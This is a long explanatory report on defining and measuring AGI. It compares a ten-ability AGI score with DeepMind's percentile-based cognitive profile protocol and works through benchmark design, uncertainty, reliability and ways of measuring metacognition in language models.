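Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. According to a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, newer models made Khoja more confident in this forecast. The 95% threshold matters because a system can reach 90% with no long-term storage, but needs at least half marks for every ability to reach 95%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but they think storage will need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

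### When a workaround succeeds

Developers often use a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and discuss two. The first uses a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to give the model the whole history of a project every time so that it doesn't have to remember any of it. The second uses search to let a model that makes up facts look them up instead.

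"A Definition of AGI" objects to using long context windows in place of long-term memory because they take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stop working for tasks that take days or weeks. It also objects to relying on search, which hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting store of its own experiences.

Under a capability-based definition, a workaround should count if it does everything that the missing ability would do. People use workarounds too, and a manager who writes everything down may do the job as well as one who remembers it. But a test has to last long enough to show whether a workaround has succeeded. Suppose an assistant has a context window of 750,000 words and takes in 20,000 words a day. In a two-day test, it will seem to have an excellent memory. The window fills up after 37 days, and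 the assistant then has to drop or summarise older material. A three-month test would show whether it lost anything important.

The rules for the AGI score aren't entirely consistent about which tools a system may use. Testers turn off search when they check whether a system invents facts, but they allow it for questions about current affairs, which a person would normally answer from memory. They also turn off "external tools" for the storage tests, but the example given is internet search, so it's unclear whether a file of the system's own notes counts as external. If the office system from earlier in this report kept such a file, one evaluator might give it several points for storage and another might give it none.

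Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness made for OpenAI's models raises the same question. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, that harness let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one discarded it after every move. People remember their reasoning between moves when they play a new game, so letting a model do the same is reasonable. The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions. Evaluators can avoid much of the argument by publishing scores with and without the workaround.

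### Weights and categories

Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten abilities equal weight because they are uncertain which matter most, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights may look arbitrary, particularly since reasoning tests strongly predict how people do on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the same may not be true of AI.

Other weights would change the result. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, it would score 66%.

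The score also depends on how the abilities are divided. The list of 16 human abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single item. Merging them would give GPT-5 a combined memory score of 20 out of 100 and an average of 61 over nine abilities. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. The stricter rules, which are meant to expose weaknesses, are also the most affected by how the abilities are divided.

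### Pass marks, graders and leaked questions

Many of the tasks have pass marks, which can hide progress or exaggerate it. A system earns 4 points for avoiding invented facts if it makes them up on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-5 made them up on more than 30%. A successor that reduced this to 6% would still get no points, but a further reduction to 4% would earn it all 4. Visual perception covers five tasks, including captioning pictures and spotting physically impossible events in videos. Success at one earns 2 points, and only success at all five earns the full 4.

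Some tasks fit the human standard poorly. A system earns a point for generating short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Most well-educated adults couldn't produce such a video without filming the real event. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people need tools to express complicated images, and treat the task as an indirect measure of imagination.

Other tasks have no pass mark, so a person has to judge the answers. The definition is a collection of tasks, not an automatic test, so evaluators can switch to better tests as they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores, but they argue that the task descriptions are clear enough for anyone to grade the answers and for readers to decide whether the grading was reasonable. Still, a small difference between two systems' scores may only come from having different graders.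 Having several people grade the same answers independently would show how large this problem is, and publishing the answers would let others check the grading.

Contamination is a problem for any test that uses public questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests. They advise evaluators to reword questions or write similar new ones, and they kept their own two sets of pattern puzzles private. They usually treat a good score on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions help, but anyone repeating the test without the private puzzles will have to find others, and the results may not be comparable.

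### Whether human abilities carry over to machines

The most serious objection is that the ten abilities may leave out important ones that a machine might lack. Factor analysis identified the ten from differences between people, so it could not detect anything that nearly every adult does equally well. Burnell and colleagues, who use their own list of ten faculties, make the related concession that some parts of human cognition may not be relevant to AI, and that AI probably has processes that people lack.

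The same test can also measure different things in people and machines. Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles in which people find the rule behind a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images, so for these models the image version largely tested visual perception. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by giving half the points for the text version and half for the image version.

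*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether AI models have a general factor like the one Spearman found in people. It treats each model like a person taking a set of tests. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the scores are missing. The main measure is the share of the variation in scores that one underlying dimension can account for. This share would be 100% if models differed in the same way on every test, and about 20% if there were five tests with nothing in common.

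For the 19 models with scores on all five main tests (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science), the share was 90%. In people it is typically 40% to 60%. Part of the reason is that newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes scores on different tests rise together. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the share fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people. A general factor in test scores doesn't establish that the models have a single general ability, because models that learn from much the same text may do well on the same tests for that reason alone.

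The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. On four tests, the share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later models. Krakauer links the decline to models that specialise in reasoning. But the last figure comes from only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give about 60%. When Krakauer analysed all the models together, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. Newer models also score near the maximum on older tests, so there are few differences to analyse. Krakauer calls the results provisional because the samples are small.

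The narrower groupings are more relevant to the AGI score. With release dates accounted for, school arithmetic correlated most strongly with coding (0.90), while competition mathematics correlated with advanced science (0.86). Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability, as CHC theory would, but in models they seem to belong to different groups. However, the link between competition mathematics and science was unstable and almost disappeared among the models from mid-2024 once Krakauer removed the general factor.

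Krakauer also found that most of the correlations between tests were negative after removing the general factor, and took this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. Much of the negative correlation comes from the arithmetic. The five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. This would make the average correlation about −0.25 whatever the tests measured, and Krakauer found −0.24.

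None of the five main tests covers long-term storage, sight, hearing or speed. Researchers would need full scores for dozens of models to find out whether all ten abilities correlate in machines. The subscores are more informative than the ten ability scores. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for working memory combines full marks for text with none for sound, and its 6 out of 10 for hearing combines full marks for transcribing speech with none for rhythm. A company that wants to transcribe meetings needs the speech score, because the overall hearing score understates how well GPT-5 transcribes.

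## Comparing a system with a sample of people

A model's score of 6 out of 10 for hearing doesn't show how many people would have scored higher. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier tests of progress toward AGI, including the AGI score, lack robust comparisons with people and leave out parts of human cognition. Google DeepMind published their three-stage protocol in March 2026. Evaluators give a system a broad set of tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and then calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

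### The ten faculties

| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Pronouncing a word clearly |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Following one voice in a noisy room |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
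| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Spotting that two statements can't both be true |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Noticing that an answer is a guess |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-restraint and flexibility | Dropping a plan that has stopped working |
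| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Repairing a faulty program |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well | Noticing that a joke has upset someone |

Problem solving and social cognition are composite abilities because each draws on several of the other eight at once. Someone calming an angry customer, for example, has to read the customer's face, remember the complaint and hold back a sharp reply.

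Burnell and colleagues drew the list from brain imaging, laboratory experiments and studies of patients, among other sources. The studies of patients partly answer the objection that the ten abilities behind the AGI score may miss skills that nearly every adult has, because doctors notice when a brain injury takes such a skill away.

The list specifies what a system should be able to do, not how. Failing to take in a correction is a learning problem, while taking it in and later losing it is a memory problem, as with the office system that forgot Monday's correction by Tuesday. If a notebook in the harness let the system retain corrections, that would count as the system's own ability, because the protocol doesn't require any particular kind of storage.

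Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, although the 2023 levels covered only non-physical tasks. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a chatbot should score lower because it has no body.

### What changes from the 2023 levels

Like the 2023 levels, the new protocol doesn't include a finished set of tasks, but it is more specific about what the tasks should be like. Each faculty should be tested in isolation and in several formats, so that a system can't do well merely by being good at multiple choice. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of human ability. Evaluators should keep the questions private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

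The case for keeping test questions private is strong. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found signs that 13.8% of them had leaked into training data. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. Leaked answers may not explain the whole fall, since a reworded question can be harder for anybody. Testing people on both versions would show how much harder the rewording made the questions.

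The levels compare a system with a different group of skilled adults for each task, while the protocol uses one representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US) for every task. As with the Portuguese translation system, this makes specialist tasks easier to pass. A system could outperform 90% of these adults at law and still be worse than nearly every lawyer.

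Giving all the tasks to the same group of people lets evaluators count how many of them do well on every faculty.

### Above the median at everything

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system that falls below the median on one or more of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

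It is tempting to call a system just above the median on all ten faculties "average", but a person with that profile would be unusual. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, like ten tosses of a coin, the share of people above the median on all ten would be

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

Spearman's results imply that faculties aren't independent. A more realistic assumption is that scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5.

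We can calculate the answer by giving each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve, one for each faculty and one extra. The person's score on a faculty is that faculty's number minus the extra one. Because the extra number affects all ten scores, any two scores have a correlation of exactly 0.5. The person is above the median on every faculty only if the extra number is the smallest of the eleven. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

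| Correlation between every pair of faculties | Share of people above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |
| 1/3 | 4% (1 in 23) |
| 1/2 | 9% (1 in 11) |
| 1 | 50% (1 in 2) |

A correlation of 0.5 between faculties is a reasonable guess. One factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation among people, which implies correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56 if there are ten faculties and every pair is equally correlated.

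A system that just clears the median everywhere is therefore more consistently able than about ten people in eleven. Those ten people would all have "significant cognitive weaknesses" by the protocol's standard for machines. Most people struggle in some situations, but they can often avoid them. Someone with a poor memory for faces can choose a job that doesn't involve meeting the public. A general-purpose system has to take whatever work its users give it, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher standard.

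The typical person's lowest score is much lower. With the same correlation of 0.5, half of the sample would have at least one faculty below the 14th percentile. A system at the 14th percentile on every faculty would therefore match the typical person's lowest score but have none of that person's strengths. Calling a system "average" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the term refers to its score on each faculty or its profile as a whole.

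Under the same assumptions, about one person in 100,000 would score at or above the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A sample of 1,000 adults would almost certainly include no such person, although ten would reach the 99th percentile on any given faculty. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a profile.

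### Averages or item-response models

To calculate a percentile, evaluators first need one score per faculty for each person and each system. The simplest method is to average the task scores. This works when everyone attempts the same tasks, but a person could need days to finish several kinds of task for each of ten faculties. If evaluators split the tasks among the participants, some people will get easier sets than others.

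Item-response models can correct for this. They estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test taker together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

- θ is the test taker's ability.
- b is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale.

In the model, someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of getting it right. With one more unit of ability, the chance rises to 73%. Two people who each answer 60% of their questions correctly have the same average score, but if one person's questions were one unit harder, the model's estimate of that person's ability is one unit higher.

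Burnell and colleagues suggest that this approach could be more robust and informative than averaging. But it assumes that a task that is hard for one test taker is hard for the others, which may not be true when some are people and some are machines. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked eighteen Vietnamese school exams by students' scores and by AI models' scores. The human and AI rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.02 for two of the models. Students scored lowest on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, while one of those two models scored 10.

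With only eighteen exams, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one, such as the third model's 0.35. It also compared whole exams instead of single questions. Even so, the results are a reason not to put people and machines on one scale of difficulty without checking. A safer method is to estimate difficulty from the human answers alone, then see whether the system mostly passes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones, as a person would. If it doesn't, a single score for the faculty will be misleading, however sophisticated the statistics.

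### Stating the uncertainty

Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, and they name three main sources of uncertainty. First, the tasks may be poor, for example because a prompt is badly worded. Second, the tasks may fail to isolate the faculty being tested, or the system may have seen them before. Third, the system may answer the same question differently each time, especially when a task has many steps.

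The choice of people is another source of error. With 1,000 adults, a percentile near the middle has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 100 adults, the margin is about 10 points, which matters a lot when a system has to pass on all ten faculties. If the system's true position is the 55th percentile on every faculty and the errors are independent, a test with 100 adults has about an 82% chance of wrongly placing it below the median on at least one.

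Evaluators could report a result as "58th percentile, probably between the 51st and 65th, from four wordings of each task and ten runs of each wording". They should claim that a system is above the median on everything only if the lower end of the range is above the 50th percentile for each of the ten faculties.

Uncertainty is also why the protocol uses the 99th percentile rather than the sample's maximum. One exceptional participant can raise the maximum by a large amount that is hard to estimate. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since the caption to its picture of the strongest profile describes a system that beats the maximum.

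### Tools, and what exactly takes the test

Psychologists usually restrict the tools that people can use in a test, much as the rules for the AGI score prohibit internet search for some tasks. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators have to decide which tools to allow separately for each test, but they insist that people should have at least the same tools as the systems.

The same tools don't always give AI systems and people the same advantage. Many AI systems can answer an arithmetic question by writing a short program and running it. Most adults can't program, so if both groups had a programming tool, the test would partly measure programming skill. Giving people a calculator instead would be fairer, but the two groups would then work under different conditions. Testing both groups with and without tools would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the tools.

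In their protocol, Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its harness, partly for practical reasons. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a bare model's score wouldn't show how the finished product performs. The researchers add that human brains have specialised modules too, so having separate parts doesn't disqualify a machine.

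The disadvantage is that the score depends on the harness, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special test setup. A profile should therefore give the name and version of both the model and the harness. Developers still need to hold the harness constant when they test whether a new round of training has helped. A hospital should test the exact package it plans to install, and test it again after every major update.

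### Getting it right every time

Most tests count how often a system is right, which can hide how unreliable it is on any particular task. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, including Burnell, measured reliability directly by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture, and in another it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and models get no tools or harness, so that the results reflect the model itself.

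| Measure | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries, by family | 100% |
| Right on all four tries and all the variants, by family | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

These models can do the tasks, but not consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

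Each family of questions has four variants, and a model tries each variant four times, giving 16 answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The best models did considerably better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped far less than it did with text. This is better for users than random errors would be, because users can learn to double-check anything that depends on a picture.

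The scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. The researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026, and kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how common they are. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about images, partly addresses this problem because model failures play no part in establishing that people can solve a question. It also found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

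Percentiles can also mislead when the questions are easy. If 90 out of 100 adults answer every question correctly, a system that answers 97% correctly outperforms at most the other ten, so it can't rank above the 10th percentile. On a harder test, the same score might put it near the top. Evaluators can avoid confusion by publishing raw scores next to the percentiles. They should also have people answer every variant four times, since anyone's attention can slip after many similar questions.

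### What exists so far

No complete profile of a real system appears to exist yet, and the three profiles in the protocol are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public.

To help fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition in March and April 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants designed tests for those four faculties or for executive functions. At the launch, Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with two of $10,000 for each of these five areas and four grand prizes of $25,000. One grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether a model withholds answers it is unsure of. Its designers tried it on eight leading models, according to *Eros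 GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from their employer, Eros Innovation.

Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, is a set of simple games. In half of them, the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon recalls a game in which Claude Haiku wrote that starting its farm had been "a critical mistake". The farm could no longer be ready in time, but the model kept building it.

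The games do seem to test flexibility, and that failure is easy to recognise. But Turn Bench is a long way from meeting the full protocol. Only five people tried the games, and all five found them trivial. That is enough to suggest that a game is easy, but too few people to place a system on a percentile scale, because the system can only outperform 0%, 20%, 40% and so on of them. To save computing costs, the program also awards a win in the farm games as soon as a model switches to the right strategy, even if the model would have blundered afterwards. zxsimon says that such blunders almost never happen.

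The prompt can also affect the result. zxsimon argues that a score reflects both what a model can do and how well the prompt brings it out, and would prefer to test each model with many prompts and report the range of scores, which Turn Bench doesn't do.

*Humanity's First Exam* comes closer to the protocol in one respect, because its designers released only about a fifth of the questions. They are seeking more questions through a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

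Even a complete profile would leave out things that users care about. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but they want evaluators to measure it for every task. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Burnell and colleagues also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how willingly it takes risks. Creativity has no category of its own, since people disagree about whether a new idea is any good. The ten faculties have no obvious place for abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

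The largest gap in the evidence is whether a system's test results predict its performance at work. There are good theoretical reasons to expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. As zxsimon notes, decades of research connect people's test results with their success at work, while little comparable research exists for language models. Until there is more, an employer can use a profile to decide which systems to try and to understand why one fails, but should still test a system on the work it will do before relying on it.

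## Defining and testing metacognition

An employer who tries a system on real work will learn how often it makes mistakes, but not which future answers will be wrong. A system with good metacognition would flag the answers it was unsure of, or ask someone before proceeding. Several definitions of AGI require this ability, but they differ on what it includes, and the evidence that language models have it is mixed.

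### How metacognition entered the definitions

Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", which is hard to test as it stands. Morris and colleagues are more specific. They want any benchmark for AGI to include three kinds of metacognitive task:

- Learning new skills. Developers can't prepare a system in advance for everything people will ask of it, so it has to learn, and to choose a sensible way of learning.
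- Knowing when to ask for help. This takes an awareness of its own limits, both before a task, when it predicts how well it will do, and afterwards, when it judges how well it did.
- Theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe, want and intend. A system that misreads its users can't reliably do what they want.

Morris and colleagues also find the first requirement in older definitions. In 2015 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, and they count that as a metacognitive condition. They give metacognitive tasks as their example of tasks that might be compulsory at some levels.

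Burnell and colleagues, who make metacognition one of their ten faculties, divide it into three parts.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The system's own abilities, limits, memory and habits | Knowing that it often miscounts objects in pictures |
| Monitoring | How its current thinking or learning is going | Judging that an answer has a 70% chance of being right |
| Control | Changing course as a result | Going back to correct a slip |

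The three parts of metacognition (self-knowledge, monitoring and control) can fail separately. In the farm game, Claude Haiku noticed its mistake but didn't correct it, which was a failure of control rather than monitoring. Monitoring is the most distinctive part, because the other two also fit into other categories. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system's knowledge of itself could simply count as knowledge about the world, and that some psychologists class control as an executive function.

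Hendrycks and colleagues do not score metacognition separately, and it is not among the 16 broad human abilities that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists from the same psychological theory. Metacognition affects the AGI score only indirectly, because a system that recognises gaps in its knowledge is more likely to earn the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

### Whether learning and theory of mind count

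Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a faculty of its own, and count only judging one's own progress and choosing a strategy as metacognition. A spam filter learns every time someone marks a message as junk, but it has no knowledge of itself. A student who skips the chapters they already know is using metacognition, because they are judging their own progress to decide what to study. Separating the two faculties is clearer than putting all learning under metacognition, since a system can be good at one and bad at the other.

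Theory of mind fits even less well, because it concerns other people's minds. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers class it as social cognition, as Burnell and colleagues do. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a view on which people don't observe their own reasons but infer them from what they did, much as an onlooker would. If that is correct, understanding oneself and understanding others may depend on the same skill, which would be a reason to count theory of mind as metacognition. But a system could predict its users' reactions very well and have no idea which of its own answers were wrong, so evaluators should score the two separately.

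The term "metacognition" is used even more loosely outside the AGI literature. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition for language models. Many papers use the term for a model that rereads and revises its answer, which it may do without judging how likely the answer was to be right.

### Capability or process

Morris and colleagues' rule is to judge a system's capabilities, not its processes. Whether requiring metacognition breaks this rule depends on the test. It seems to, because metacognition is by definition about a system's own processes.

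Suppose two assistants each ask for help with the same 20 tasks out of 100, and these are the 20 they would have got wrong. One has an internal signal of uncertainty, and the other follows its developers' rule to ask about anything involving tax. A capability-based definition should give them the same score on these tasks. The evaluator can test for the difference without looking inside either assistant by adding unfamiliar tasks that don't involve tax. The second assistant will then stop asking at the right times, and its score will fall.

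A definition like Morris and colleagues', which sets requirements for capabilities rather than processes, can require a system to ask for help when it would otherwise fail, including on new kinds of task. It can't require the system to have an accurate internal representation of its own uncertainty, because that is a claim about process, though such a representation may explain the capability.

### Calibration and discrimination

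The simplest test of monitoring is to ask a system how confident it is in each answer and compare its confidence with whether the answer was correct. Suppose three systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 15% on 40 answers (6 right) | Yes | 0.105 | 0.875 |
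| C | 99% on the same 60 answers as B, 60% on the same 40 | No | 0.191 | 0.875 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, because it claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. System B is also calibrated, since it is right on 54 of the 60 answers it gives 90% confidence and on 6 of the 40 it gives 15%. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. This property is called discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity in psychology.

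The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For B it is

(54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.85² + 34 × 0.15²) ÷ 100 = 0.105

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of these pairs, and 528 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 264) ÷ 2,400 = 0.875. Every pair is a tie for A, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

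System C is badly overconfident but discriminates exactly as well as B, so it is much easier to repair than A. Anyone who has seen enough of C's results can read its "99%" as 90% and its "60%" as 15%. No such conversion helps with A, because it reports the same confidence for every answer.

The difference can affect scores when a system may decline to answer. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, declining never raises the score, so even a guess with a 15% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses a point, A's best policy is to answer everything, which scores 60 − 40 = 20 points. B can answer only the 60 questions it is confident about and score 54 − 6 = 48 points.

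A simpler statistic is the guessing rate, which measures how often a system guesses when it doesn't know. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. A system with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a guessing rate of 25%. A system that declines every question has a perfect rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the number of right answers.

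### Separating self-knowledge from knowledge

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) objects that the Brier score and the usual measures of calibration mix up how much a model knows with how well it monitors itself. A fourth system, D, that got 95 questions right and reported 95% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.0475, less than half of B's. It would therefore look like the best of the four at judging itself, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

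AUROC avoids that mistake, but it has weaknesses when systems differ in accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore recommends a measure from psychology called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta d-prime") wherever possible. Meta-d′ builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart, such as X-rays with and without a fracture. A d′ of 0 is chance performance. If half the X-rays show a fracture and the reader has no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 1 means getting 69% right and a d′ of 2 means getting 84% right.

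Meta-d′ works backwards from the reader's confidence. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the same match between confidence and correctness. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Suppose that one system has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, while another has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9. The first system's confidence is the better guide to its errors, but its M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) is only 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the second. The first system's confidence therefore leaves out much of the information behind its answers, while the second's leaves out little. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information used to answer, and a ratio above 1 means that confidence must also draw on other information.

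The M-ratio is suited to evaluating metacognition itself. A hospital choosing between the two systems should care more about accuracy and how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the first system does better on both.

Meta-d′ needs questions with two possible answers, but most of what people ask a language model is open-ended. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied it to open-ended questions anyway, which forced the M-ratio to be near 1 for any model. The current version instead uses a measure based on how much information confidence carries about correctness. It also withdraws the finding that more accurate models monitored themselves less efficiently, because the effect disappeared once the automatic marking stopped favouring answers of a certain length. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* acknowledges that psychologists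 have begun to question whether the M-ratio is independent of ability and of a general tendency to be confident.

A single metacognition score may hide differences between areas of knowledge. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites tests of four models on trivia questions, in which each model's self-monitoring varied substantially across four such areas. The size of those differences is doubtful if they rest on M-ratios, since trivia questions are usually open-ended. Even so, it is reasonable to find the area where a model monitors itself worst, train it there, and check that the other areas haven't suffered.

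### Making a model bet on its own answers

Research on whether language models know what they know goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can check on multiple-choice questions whether the options it assigns an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, describes this kind of calibration as a rudimentary, implicit form of self-knowledge. It doesn't show that the model can use those probabilities to make decisions.

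Asking the model how sure it is creates a different problem, because it can produce a plausible answer by imitating the many statements of confidence in its training text, without consulting anything internal. Ackerman avoided this by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a trial that looks too hard.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the number they get right together. Beforehand, it sees how well the teammate did on similar questions. A model with good self-knowledge should keep the questions it will get right. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, System B could keep its 60 confident answers (54 right) and delegate the other 40 (24 right), for a total of 78. System A has no basis for choosing which questions to delegate, so its team would get about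 60 right whichever it chose.

Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on 447 hard science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form. After removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, Ackerman found a weak link between the questions a model had answered correctly in an earlier test and the ones it chose to keep. The highest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When Ackerman used the probabilities behind the earlier answers instead of whether they were right, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Models therefore seem to have some internal signal of confidence and to make partial use of it.

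The models also relied on misleading cues when delegating. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. OpenAI's models mostly preferred to answer for themselves, even when their teammate was much better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a higher score than the better player would have got alone. The margin was 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

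The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is given a question from the earlier test, told that its answer was wrong, and asked for a different one, without being shown what it said the first time. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the original answer had been "lost in transmission".

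Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some of them may have been picking an unlikely option or adding randomness. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose results Ackerman couldn't explain this way on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They weren't the models that did best at delegating, which suggests that predicting one's own answer and judging how likely it is to be right are separate skills.

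Other experiments in Liu and colleagues' survey are just as uneven:

- Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but they don't improve as they become familiar with it.
- Long reasoning can raise a model's accuracy while making its self-assessment worse.
- In debates, two opponents can both end up with a confidence in winning that can't be right for both.
- GPT-5 could describe how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not.

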